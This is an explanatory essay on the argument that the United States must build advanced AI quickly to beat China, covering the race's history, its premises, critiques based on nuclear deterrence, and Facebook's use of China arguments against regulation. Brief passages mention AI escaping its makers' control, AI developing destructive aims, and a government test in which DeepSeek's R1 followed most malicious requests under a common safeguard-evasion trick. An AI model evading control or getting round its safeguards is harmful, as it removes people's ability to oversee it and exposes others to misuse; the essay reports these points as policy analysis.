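# The AI race with China as a reason for building advanced AI quickly

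## What people mean by an AI race with China

Since about 2017, American technology executives and officials have described the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between the United States and China. Many of them conclude that the US must develop advanced AI fast because otherwise China will get there first (the race argument). The two countries are rivals in AI. Both governments treat it as a source of national power, nearly all the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, and the US government restricts the chips that China may buy. But "the AI race" can mean any of three contests, and a country could win one while losing another.

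### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, and by extension the companies that build them. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes these models as general-purpose, meaning they can handle many kinds of task, whereas an older program might only play chess or read X-rays.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. The threshold is vague. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that many researchers now expect AGI within a decade, while a few maintain that it has already arrived. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice.

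Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to train and run AI. Developers often measure the compute used to train a model in floating point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Compute matters to the rivalry because the best AI chips come from American designers, above all Nvidia, and the US government can decide who may buy them. Its export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China. The Biden administration issued the main controls in October 2022 and 2023, according to *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), the China scholar Kyle Chan's testimony to a US House of Representatives committee.

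A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model behaves. Most leading American AI companies keep their models' weights secret and sell access to the models. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that users can also modify such a model without restriction. Many Chinese companies release their models this way, and Airbnb's customer service software relies heavily on one of these models, Alibaba's Qwen.

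### Three contests with one name

One contest is military. Each side wants to put AI into its weapons, cyber operations and intelligence work sooner or better than the other. *AI Nationalism* (2018), an essay by the British investor Ian Hogarth, uses "arms race" literally for this contest and figuratively for everything else. Much of this military work does not need frontier AI. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet and head of a Pentagon advisory board, gave an example in a talk at a Washington think tank, published as *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017). He suggested using software to watch scenes in which nothing changes for hours, because soldiers doing this get bored and miss things.

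A country would win this contest if AI made its forces clearly stronger than its opponent's. Hogarth thought that in the extreme case, the country that invested earliest and most aggressively might reach military supremacy. Usually, as with most weapons, a lead lasts until the other side copies it or finds a counter. It may also be hard to know who leads. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI the way analysts count planes or missiles, so two governments could each go into a war expecting to win.

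A second contest is to spread AI through the economy, a process called diffusion, and to sell it abroad. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, argue that this is the contest that matters. They think the advantage goes to whichever country builds AI into its factories, transport and public services, even if its models are slightly worse. They draw on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who holds that wide deployment usually brings more benefit than small gains in performance do.

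What counts as winning here depends on the measure. According to Chan, Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, while American companies earned far more direct revenue from theirs. Other possible measures are the share of firms that use AI and its effect on productivity. None of these measures has a level that would end the race. One country's gain also need not be the other's loss, since an American firm that runs a cheap Chinese model saves money.

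The remaining contest is to reach AGI or superintelligence first. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to do this, a reference to the American project that built the atomic bomb. This contest has something like a finish line, but it is unclear where the line is because people agree so little on what AGI is.

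Reaching advanced AI first would decide the race only if it gave the winner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals permanently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". The usual explanation of how a small lead could grow that large is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research faster.

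When people say that a lead of months could decide everything, they have in mind a process in which each generation of AI shortens the time needed to build the next. Suppose two laboratories are six months apart, and each needs a year to build every new generation. The follower stays half a generation behind indefinitely. Suppose instead that each generation halves the time needed to build the next, so that the first takes twelve months, the second six and the third three. The leader finishes its fifth generation after a little more than 23 months, when the follower has not quite finished its second. Real research would not speed up so smoothly, because making chips and running experiments would still take time.

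The leader would still have to turn better AI into power over others. Analysts discuss routes such as cyberattacks that cripple an enemy's military command, and AI that could find the submarines and mobile missile launchers that nuclear deterrence depends on. Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures, and others who think that spies would soon erase any lead.

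The technology analyst Dan Wang wrote at the end of 2025 that Chinese laboratories trail American ones, but not by years, and would probably follow closely if an American laboratory built a superintelligence. Unless the advantage were decisive at once, he argued, the US would lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. Sam Roggeveen quotes Wang in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* and responds that the bomb's history supports both sides. The Second World War would have gone differently if Nazi Germany or Japan had built it first, but it is much less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made a great difference in the Cold War. The disagreement therefore depends on how far behind the follower is and how long the leader needs to turn better AI into lasting dominance.

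Political speech usually combines the three contests. At a congressional hearing reported in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, Dmitri Alperovitch, chairman of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, said that AI would transform "every industry, every battlefield, and every government". President Donald Trump said in 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Such statements make the economic and military contests sound all-or-nothing, though the evidence above suggests that only the race to superintelligence might be.

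### How the idea took hold

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, translated it into English as *Full Translation* (2017). The plan called for China's AI to match that of the most advanced countries by 2020, and for "some technologies and applications" to reach a world-leading level by 2025. Chinese AI theory, technology and applications were all to lead the world by 2030, "making China the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

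China's 2017 AI development plan lists national defence among its goals, along with health care, pensions, city management, economic growth and "social stability". These goals do not mention a race to superintelligence. The plan also acknowledges that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, traced China's enthusiasm for AI to two matches of the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's British subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Korean master Lee Sedol while more than 280 million people in China watched. In May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, and the plan followed less than two months later. Kai-Fu Lee called the matches China's "Sputnik Moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened Americans into the space race in 1957.

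Rogier Creemers, a legal scholar who helped translate the plan, placed it in a long tradition of central planning in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017). He said that it was "not a moonshot". A moonshot has one clear objective, whereas the plan was closer to a wish list, with some items included to keep rival ministries content. Creemers took it seriously because it had real money and political effort behind it, but he thought that it was mostly about China's own problems and that reading it as a plot for world domination was a mistake. Researchers at MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, later wrote that mayors, university presidents and provincial officials learned from the 2030 goal that promoting AI would bring rewards, and were left to find the means themselves.

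American technologists saw the plan as a challenge. Metz (2018), in *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*, a *New York Times* article, likened it to the Apollo 11 Moon landing, a comparison that Creemers had rejected. In November 2017, Schmidt had said that China would catch up by 2020, that "by 2025 they will be better than us", and that China would dominate the AI industries by 2030. Schmidt presented the Chinese government's targets as forecasts and overstated the one for 2025, which covered only some technologies.

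Schmidt's own, milder forecast later in the same session was that the American lead would probably continue for five years, by which time the two countries might be level. Schmidt wanted a national strategy, more money for basic research and easier immigration for scientists, and did not mind whether fear or ambition moved the country to act ("I don't care how we get there"). According to Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), Schmidt also disliked the phrase "arms race", partly because AI is much more than a weapon.

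Two works of 2018 brought the rivalry to a wider audience. Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* is mainly about the economic contest. Lee believed that AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, in which hard work, capital and large amounts of data mattered more than brilliant research, and that China had the edge in these. An interview about the book, IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, contains an early and modest form of the race argument. If the US held back self-driving trucks to protect drivers' jobs, Lee said, "the only outcome is that China will catch up", and would then export the technology to everyone else. Yet Lee thought the question of who would win was a distraction from the larger danger of mass unemployment in both countries. The large language models behind today's rivalry came later, which counts against the premise that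 the age of discovery was over.

Hogarth's essay, published in June 2018, covered all three contests. Hogarth predicted that progress in machine learning would unsettle economies and armies, and that governments would respond by protecting their own AI companies and blocking foreign takeovers. The resulting competition might speed up AI development and bring AGI sooner. Hogarth was not recommending this. He called nationalism "a dangerous path" and ended the essay by hoping that countries would come to treat AI as a global public good.

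The Sputnik comparison returned in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled American ones with far less compute than people had thought necessary. DeepSeek had trained it on chips that Nvidia built to reduced specifications so that it could sell them in China under the export controls. According to *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026), American officials treated the chips as proof that the controls leaked and needed tightening, while Chinese state media treated them as proof that the controls had failed. Liu and Widder conclude that talk of a race helps to create one, because governments use it to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as evidence that a race is under way.

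The main dates up to December 2026 are these:

- July 2017: China's State Council issues its AI development plan, with the goal of leading the world by 2030.
- 2021: The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, writes that "we must win the AI competition", a line quoted in an essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry.
- October 2022: The Biden administration restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chip-making tools to China. It adds further controls in 2023.
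- November 2024: The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommends a government programme to reach AGI first.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1. Nvidia loses nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.
- July 2025: The Trump administration publishes an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title, a phrase that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite as a sign of how far the idea had travelled.
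- July 2026: The Chinese company Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3, and Washington and Silicon Valley again ask who is winning.
- September and November 2026: Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, meet in Washington and then in Shenzhen, with AI among the subjects of their talks.

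## The argument that America must build advanced AI first

People usually give the race argument in a sentence or two, which hides how much it assumes. Written out in full, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone will build advanced AI soon, whatever any one company or country does.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain a large and lasting advantage.
3. China is close behind the United States and is trying to get there first.
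4. A Chinese lead would be much worse for the world than an American one.
5. Caution, such as safety testing or regulation, slows American developers and so costs them the lead.

Conclusion: the United States must develop advanced AI fast.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone might think China's government is dangerous, for instance, but doubt that a lead of a few months matters. The argument also relies on a claim its supporters state less often, that rushing is less dangerous than coming second. If AI built in a hurry escaped its makers' control, it would matter little which country had built it.

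### Five statements of the case

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay against what he saw as a panic about AI. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, he wrote that the "single greatest risk of AI" is that "China wins global AI dominance" and the West does not. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party treats AI as a tool for controlling people and intends to spread it wherever China runs 5G phone networks, lends money for infrastructure or supplies apps like TikTok. The essay closed by urging companies and governments to drive Western AI to "absolute global dominance", according to Fortune's *Marc Andreessen blasts AI moral panic* (2023).

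This argument depends almost entirely on the premise that a Chinese lead in AI would be much worse than an American one. Andreessen's version does not depend on AGI. He saw little danger in moving quickly because he also thought that AI has no goals of its own and is no more likely than a toaster to decide to kill people.

Also in 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. Prasad and Welch replied in *AI Race*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that a pause would be too risky for the US. They distinguish a definite race, such as a marathon, from an indefinite one, such as two hikers running from a bear. The hikers have no finish line, but whoever is behind at any moment is in danger. Prasad and Welch think AI is an indefinite race, in which nobody wins permanently but falling behind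 even briefly could be harmful.

Prasad and Welch give two reasons. First, a country with economically transformative AI might grow so much faster than its rivals that the gap in national income kept widening, and the country with the bigger economy tends to win a large war. In the Second World War, America's car industry helped it build tanks and aircraft in numbers that Germany and Japan could not match. Second, if China briefly drew level with the US and did not expect this to last, Xi might decide to move against Taiwan while he could. Prasad and Welch call this "temporal claustrophobia", the historian Nick Mulder's phrase for the now-or-never pressure on leaders who expect their position to get worse.

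This version is easier to defend than most because it needs only a temporary advantage. But temporal claustrophobia can also count against it. One of Mulder's examples is Japan in 1941, whose leaders attacked the US because they thought they would only become more dependent on it. If China kept falling further behind, it would be in a similar position, so a growing American lead might cause the war that Prasad and Welch want to deter. They also say their conclusion holds only if worries about AI's "existential safety", meaning its potential to destroy humanity, don't become overwhelming.

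Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most complete case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). The chapter uses all five premises. Aschenbrenner thought AGI might arrive around 2027 and superintelligence soon afterwards. He argued that billions of automated scientists and engineers would then make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

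Aschenbrenner used the Gulf War of 1991 to show what such a lead is worth. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced and destroyed it in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that "a lead of mere months" might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly.

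Aschenbrenner warned readers not to count China out. He argued that it could already make usable AI chips, and that in ten years it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the entire US has. It could also steal what it lacked, because American laboratories guarded their secrets so badly. However, he left more room for caution than the race argument's conclusion suggests. He wanted the US to have a lead of about two years so that it could "cash in" part of it, for example by stopping for six months at a critical point to check that its AI was safe. With a lead of only two months, he thought, the US could not pause like this without losing its lead.

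Several of Aschenbrenner's predictions can now be checked against events. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to treat AI as a national security emergency and take over the leading laboratories. Instead, it made commercial deals and loosened export controls.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a more diplomatic "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would gain military superiority by securing its chip supply, building AI quickly and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy, until even its opponents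 were better off accepting the offer than competing. Amodei hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

The entente needs a clear lead but not a permanent one, since diplomacy is supposed to make it last. When Amodei wrote the essay, he expected AI's ability to build better AI to matter less than people might imagine. By January 2026 he was more worried. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might be only a year or two from building its successors by itself, and that the leader could then gain a "runaway advantage".

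In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark rejects the whole plan as "fundamentally flawed" and against America's own security interests, mainly because he expects that nobody will be able to control the AI that wins the race. Amodei thinks AI could develop destructive aims, but he disagrees that this is inevitable, or that theory alone shows it to be probable. The two men therefore disagree about how likely the coalition is to keep control of the AI it builds, and someone who shares Tegmark's estimate has no reason to want either country to hurry.

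The most recent of these statements is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May that describes two possible futures. In one, the US has tightened its export controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead and its lead is growing, so China does not match America's 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the US has done neither. Chinese models are only a few months behind, China has put them to use faster, and its cheap systems are spreading through poorer countries. Like Prasad and Welch, Anthropic denies that the race has a finish line.

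Anthropic mostly proposes slowing China down, whereas the race argument concludes that America must speed up. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that without chips, autocracies would fall a few years behind, and democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully. Someone could therefore accept all five premises and still want American companies to go more slowly than they could. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, so the policy it recommends would help its business. That is a reason to check its evidence, though it does not make the argument wrong.

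### A version without AGI

One version of the race argument is about diffusion, meaning whose AI the world uses, rather than AGI. It applies to AI that already exists, so it does not depend on predicting when more powerful AI will arrive. The country that leads in diffusion would gain faster economic growth, and influence over countries that depend on its chips, models and data centres. Anthropic accepts that China could win this way with slightly weaker models if it used them more widely at home and sold them cheaply abroad.

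This version of the argument gives little reason to build superintelligence in a hurry. A country that trails in adoption can catch up later, as countries have with earlier technologies, so a few months matter much less.

The two versions can even lead to opposite policies. Some people argue that the US should sell AI chips to China so that the world keeps relying on American technology. That makes some sense if the contest is for customers. Amodei, who is thinking of the race to powerful AI, compares selling the chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

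### Would someone else build it anyway?

Amodei writes that "if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He adds that if every company in the democratic world stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and that he sees no way to persuade them not to. Tegmark has noticed the same reasoning among people who work on AI safety. They say that superintelligence is inevitable and conclude that their own side had better build it.

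"Inevitable" might mean that the technology will arrive eventually, or that it will arrive at about the same time whatever the speaker does. The race argument depends on the second claim, which is much more doubtful when the speaker is in the lead. A company in tenth place can give up without changing the date, but if the leader gives up, the technology won't arrive until the next competitor builds it.

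For a single American company, that wait would be short, because its American rivals are close behind. So Amodei's remark is roughly right about companies, but less clearly right about the US as a whole. Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, so a general American halt would delay the most advanced AI by at least that long.

The delay would probably be longer, because China's speed depends partly on America's. Anthropic says Chinese models are close to American ones because of smuggled or rented American chips and distillation, as well as talented researchers. Aschenbrenner expected China to steal American methods, and to make an all-out effort only once its leaders had seen from American progress what was at stake. If they are right, slower progress in America would slow China too. Amodei's own plan assumes that governments can change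 the timing, since it relies on export controls to hold China back for years.

Supporters of the race argument say that an American halt would slow China down but not stop it. China has capable engineers and plenty of electricity, and copying American work helps them move faster but isn't essential. If the halt lasted long enough, supporters argue, China would take the lead.

The other reply is that both countries could stop only under an agreement, and that no agreement would hold. Aschenbrenner contrasts such an agreement with the nuclear treaties of the 1980s, which left each side with thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained a country almost nothing. An agreement not to build superintelligence would be more like complete nuclear disarmament, in which the first country to cheat could overpower the rest. This is a serious objection, but it assumes that a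 short lead is decisive. If it is not, cheating gains a country less and an agreement is easier to keep. The claim that some country will build superintelligence anyway therefore depends heavily on how much there is to gain from being first.

### Would being first give a lasting advantage?

Few people doubt that AI will affect the balance of power. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), opens by saying that it will. The race argument includes the stronger claim that the leading country could stay ahead and could overpower, or at least coerce, its rivals.

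The case that a leader would stay ahead relies on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic argues that compute strengthens this effect, because a company with more compute can run more experiments and so gains more from each round of improvement. Amodei adds that the usual defences would not help a country that had fallen behind, because it could answer drones with drones and cyberattacks with cyberdefence only if its AI were about as good as the attacker's.

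These are reasons to expect a lead to grow for a while, but they are weaker evidence of how long it would last. Amodei thinks export controls can hold China back for a few years at most, because after that China will make its own chips. The leader would therefore have to make its advantage permanent within those years.

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle, but Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could overcome them. He expected it to find submarines and mobile launchers, sabotage weapons on the ground with millions of mouse-sized drones, and use robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every missile that was still launched.

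The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage et al., RAND, 2025). He argues that nuclear weapons changed world politics because they let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet nobody can safely invade it. A country that grew enormously rich through AI would still be unable to safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

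Fearon reasons that escaping it would require AI to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. The first strike would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to succeed, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If it had a thousand independent steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, the chance that all of them worked would be about 37 percent. Backups would improve the odds, but the attacker would still not know what they were, and one surviving submarine could destroy several cities.

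The defender also has many cheap ways to make the attacker's task harder. It can build decoys, move at random, cut its command systems off from outside networks and send orders using codes printed on paper. If submarines became easy to find in the oceans, Fearon notes, the US, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Better missile defences would lead countries to deliver bombs by other means. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly out of concern about American missile defence. Smugglers get huge quantities of drugs across borders and might be able to get small nuclear devices across too. Fearon seems to doubt that AI could detect all such smuggling, but gives no argument against it.

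Amodei accepts that the nuclear deterrent may survive but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. An attacker might take over a country gradually through propaganda and surveillance, without giving it a clear moment to threaten nuclear war. Or it might invade with drones and bet that the defender would not start a nuclear war over them. Fearon's answer to that bet is that nuclear states in a crisis are in something like an auction, where each bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and a country fighting for its survival will usually bid higher than one trying to conquer it. He says less about gradual takeover, but he calls it fanciful that AI could bring a huge majority of people to believe whatever its owner wanted, and expects it to cause more distrust and division instead.

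Another objection is that the defender might not have time to build Fearon's countermeasures before the attacker strikes. FAI's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and produce. The leading country could then build the means for a first strike faster than a weaker one could respond. Fearon expects the attacker to face delays, since even a brilliant design needs factories, testing and trained forces. Whether those delays would give the defender enough time depends on how much of that work AI and robots could do. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two researchers say that fast progress might open "windows of vulnerability", and recommend that governments start looking for weaknesses in their nuclear systems now.

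Fearon is more convincing about conquest. The US and China can both strengthen their nuclear forces, which would protect them from conquest whichever country led in AI. Amodei also thinks nuclear-armed democracies should do this, though he isn't certain it would work. But Fearon grants that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons, and that a one-sided advantage in cyberwarfare could matter a great deal for a time. A lead in AI could therefore be very valuable without being decisive. There is good reason to want such a lead, but less reason to take great risks for it than if it were decisive.

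### Would a Chinese lead be much worse?

Much of the evidence for this premise comes from what China's government has already done. In Xinjiang, the region where most of the country's Uyghur minority live, state security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and intercepted communications to monitor the population. Aschenbrenner adds that China put a million Uyghurs in camps, censors text messages, and has taken families to police stations because their children attended protests abroad. Anthropic says Chinese exports of surveillance technology have helped other autocrats suppress dissent.

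Advanced AI could make such a government much harder to remove. Dictators have always needed police and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. Machines that did this work would not refuse. AI could also read everyone's messages and identify disloyal people before they organised. Aschenbrenner thinks this could end the risk of coups and revolts, and so make a dictatorship permanent.

Anthropic also cites weaker safety practices among Chinese developers. In an American government test, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round its safeguards. The American models tested complied with 8 percent. The criticism of R1 is fair, but companies can fix such weaknesses, and they are little evidence of how China's government would use a lead in AI.

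Kerry McInerney, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) that the language of an AI arms race presents the US and China as clashing civilisations and revives old racist fears of Asia. Phrases such as "The free world must prevail" and "We win, they lose" are open to this criticism.

Supporters can reply that their case rests on the Chinese government's record, not on any claim about Chinese culture. Amodei writes that he feels no animus towards China, and that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. This answers the charge as far as his own argument goes. But talk of civilisations makes it easy to slide from "China represses its own people" to "China would use AI to rule everyone else", and the evidence for the second claim is thinner. Selling surveillance equipment to governments that want it doesn't show that China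 would try to conquer other countries. Aschenbrenner, who raises the possibility of world conquest, admits that he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends. He argues that with so much at stake, nobody should have to trust its intentions.

The same caution applies to whoever would control superintelligence in America. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he worries about, democratic governments second and AI companies fourth, though he admits that the last is awkward to say as the head of one. Democracies have laws and customs that stop leaders from turning the army and the intelligence services on their own citizens. These safeguards work partly because such an act needs many people's cooperation, but a leader with a drone army would need very few people. He says some of the safeguards are already weakening in some democracies. He wants a ban on using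 AI for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, and strict oversight of autonomous weapons.

Amodei's critics doubt that a company like Anthropic is well placed to ask for this. According to The Decoder, they point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps US immigration authorities track migrants. Amodei answers that democracies need AI to defend themselves against autocracies, and should use it for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries.

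The comparison still favours the US. It has elections, courts and a free press, and China has nothing of comparable strength. But these institutions are less reliable safeguards the more powerful AI is assumed to be. Fearon argues that if AI really could give its owner godlike powers, racing for them would make little sense, because no safeguard would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with them.

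## Facebook's use of the China argument, and others' use of Facebook

Since 2018, executives at Facebook, whose parent company was renamed Meta in 2021, have told American politicians that restricting the company would help China. Some people who worry about the dangers of AI have treated Facebook itself as a careless competitor that more cautious companies had to beat.

### The courtship of Beijing

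China has blocked Facebook since 2009 because the company did not comply with Chinese censorship rules. *Facebook whistleblower undercuts Zuckerberg's China defense against breaking up Big Tech* (McGregor and Barrett, 2021) describes how Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, spent years trying to get back into the country. In 2014 he showed China's internet regulator, Lu Wei, his copy of a book of Xi Jinping's speeches. In 2015 he gave a 20-minute talk in Chinese at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and in 2016 he jogged through smog in Tiananmen Square. Facebook also reportedly spent years building a censored version of its service for China but never released it.

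Facebook's efforts to win favor in China failed, but Chinese businesses could still buy Facebook ads to reach customers abroad. Analysts estimated in 2021 that these ads brought in $5 billion a year, and Meta reported about $18 billion in revenue from China for 2024. Facebook therefore had a large and growing business with Chinese companies while Zuckerberg was warning Congress about them.

### A reason not to break up the company

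In April 2018 the Senate questioned Zuckerberg about Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had improperly obtained data on 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked what legal changes could prevent another such case. One of Zuckerberg's answers, which Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* gives in full, was that Congress should leave room for innovation. He accepted that companies should get special consent before using facial recognition, but said American firms had to be able to develop it, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

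This was an early version of the premise that America will lose its lead if it is cautious. China was ahead in facial recognition, with three billion-dollar companies that did nothing else, while the US had none. But Quartz attributed this largely to the Chinese government, which backed the companies and used their products for public surveillance. American privacy rules had little to do with it. In November 2021 Facebook gave up much of the technology it had defended. It shut down the system that recognised people in photos, citing public concern and unclear rules, and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people.

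Zuckerberg had also prepared to use the argument if a senator asked about breaking up Facebook. He left his notes on the table during a break in the hearing, and an Associated Press photographer took a picture of them. According to the notes, he was to call American technology companies a key national asset and reply that "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Few people were then talking about actually breaking up the company, according to Bloomberg's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup*.

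Zuckerberg also had a more ordinary defence in the same notes, that Facebook had only 6 percent of a $650 billion advertising market. That figure is relevant to whether Facebook was a monopoly. The China argument is irrelevant to that question, because a company can be useful to its country abroad and still treat customers and competitors unfairly at home.

By July 2018 Zuckerberg was making the argument in public. The technology site Recode asked him whether he feared calls to break up Facebook, and he replied that if American companies did not spread around the world, "the alternative, frankly, is going to be the Chinese companies". He added that Chinese companies did not share Silicon Valley's values and would be less willing to help if the government learned of election interference or terrorism. Axios' *Tech giants' new defense* (2018) reported that the argument also appealed to people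 outside the industry. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought a break-up was worth debating but worried that Chinese companies would replace the American ones.

James Lewis, a former State Department official, told Axios that Chinese companies would face significant obstacles abroad because few foreign customers trusted them to keep data from the Chinese government. TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, soon overcame those obstacles and became hugely popular in the US, so Zuckerberg was right to expect serious Chinese competition. But TikTok succeeded even though Facebook still owned Instagram and WhatsApp. Zuckerberg's argument also assumed that separate companies would have competed with TikTok less well than Facebook did. People who wanted a break-up expected the opposite, because the separated companies would also have to compete with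 each other.

In May 2019 Chris Hughes, one of Facebook's founders, called on the US government to break up the company. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, responded in a CNBC interview that people were also worried about the size and power of Chinese technology companies, and that nobody was going to break those up. Her argument assumed that China would leave its largest companies alone. Within two years, the Chinese government had halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group and fined its affiliate Alibaba about $2.8 billion for abusing its market power.

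Zuckerberg explained his change of attitude in a speech at Georgetown University in October 2019. He said Facebook had failed to enter China because it could not accept the censorship rules. "They never let us in," he said, adding that the company was now freer to speak up for its values. Facebook was under pressure at the time to police false claims in political advertisements, and Zuckerberg defended its permissive rules by contrasting them with Chinese control of the internet. He also cited reports that TikTok censored mentions of protests. The contrast is a fair reason to value free expression, but it does not settle whether a company should take money to spread a politician's false claims.

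Less than a week later he defended Libra, Facebook's planned digital currency, by telling a House committee that China was moving quickly to launch something similar. Regulators resisted Libra anyway, and its backers abandoned it in early 2022.

The argument had its largest audience in July 2020, when the heads of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google testified to Congress about competition law. In written testimony released beforehand, Zuckerberg said China was building an internet based on very different ideas and was "exporting their vision to other countries". Frier (2020) reported in *TikTok CEO calls out Mark Zuckerberg for attacks 'disguised as patriotism'* that Kevin Mayer, TikTok's new chief executive, replied before the hearing began. Mayer accused Facebook of using patriotism to drive TikTok out of the US, and said it was introducing a copy of TikTok, called Reels, after an earlier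 copy had failed.

Mayer had as much to gain as Zuckerberg, since President Trump was threatening to ban TikTok. Mayer's reply gives a good reason to suspect Facebook's motives, but it doesn't address the worry that the Chinese government could force ByteDance to censor videos or hand over data. Congress could have dealt with that worry, which was about ByteDance's ownership, and also broken up Facebook.

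### Two former employees and a court

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, challenged the idea that the company protected Americans from Chinese influence. She told the Senate in October 2021 that her team had tracked Chinese users who used Facebook to watch Uyghurs around the world. She said the company's counterespionage team was too small for the amount of such activity. McGregor and Barrett add that Chinese government offices bought advertisements on Facebook to reach foreigners, and that Chinese state media ran some of the platform's most popular accounts. An American company can counter Chinese influence only if it spends enough on stopping such uses of its platform, and Haugen complained that Facebook put growth and profit first.

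Sarah Wynn-Williams, who had worked on Facebook's policy towards foreign governments, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that the company had worked with Chinese officials on censorship tools while trying to enter the country. She also said that it had briefed them on AI from 2015, and that Meta's Llama models had later helped Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality". It said that Zuckerberg's interest in China had been public for years and that it did not operate its services there.

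Meta's answer does not refute the accusation about censorship tools, because Wynn-Williams was describing the past and journalists had reported on that work years earlier. The claim about the AI briefings is harder to assess because it relies mainly on her account and documents she supplied. Anyone could download Llama, so Chinese developers could learn from it without secret help.

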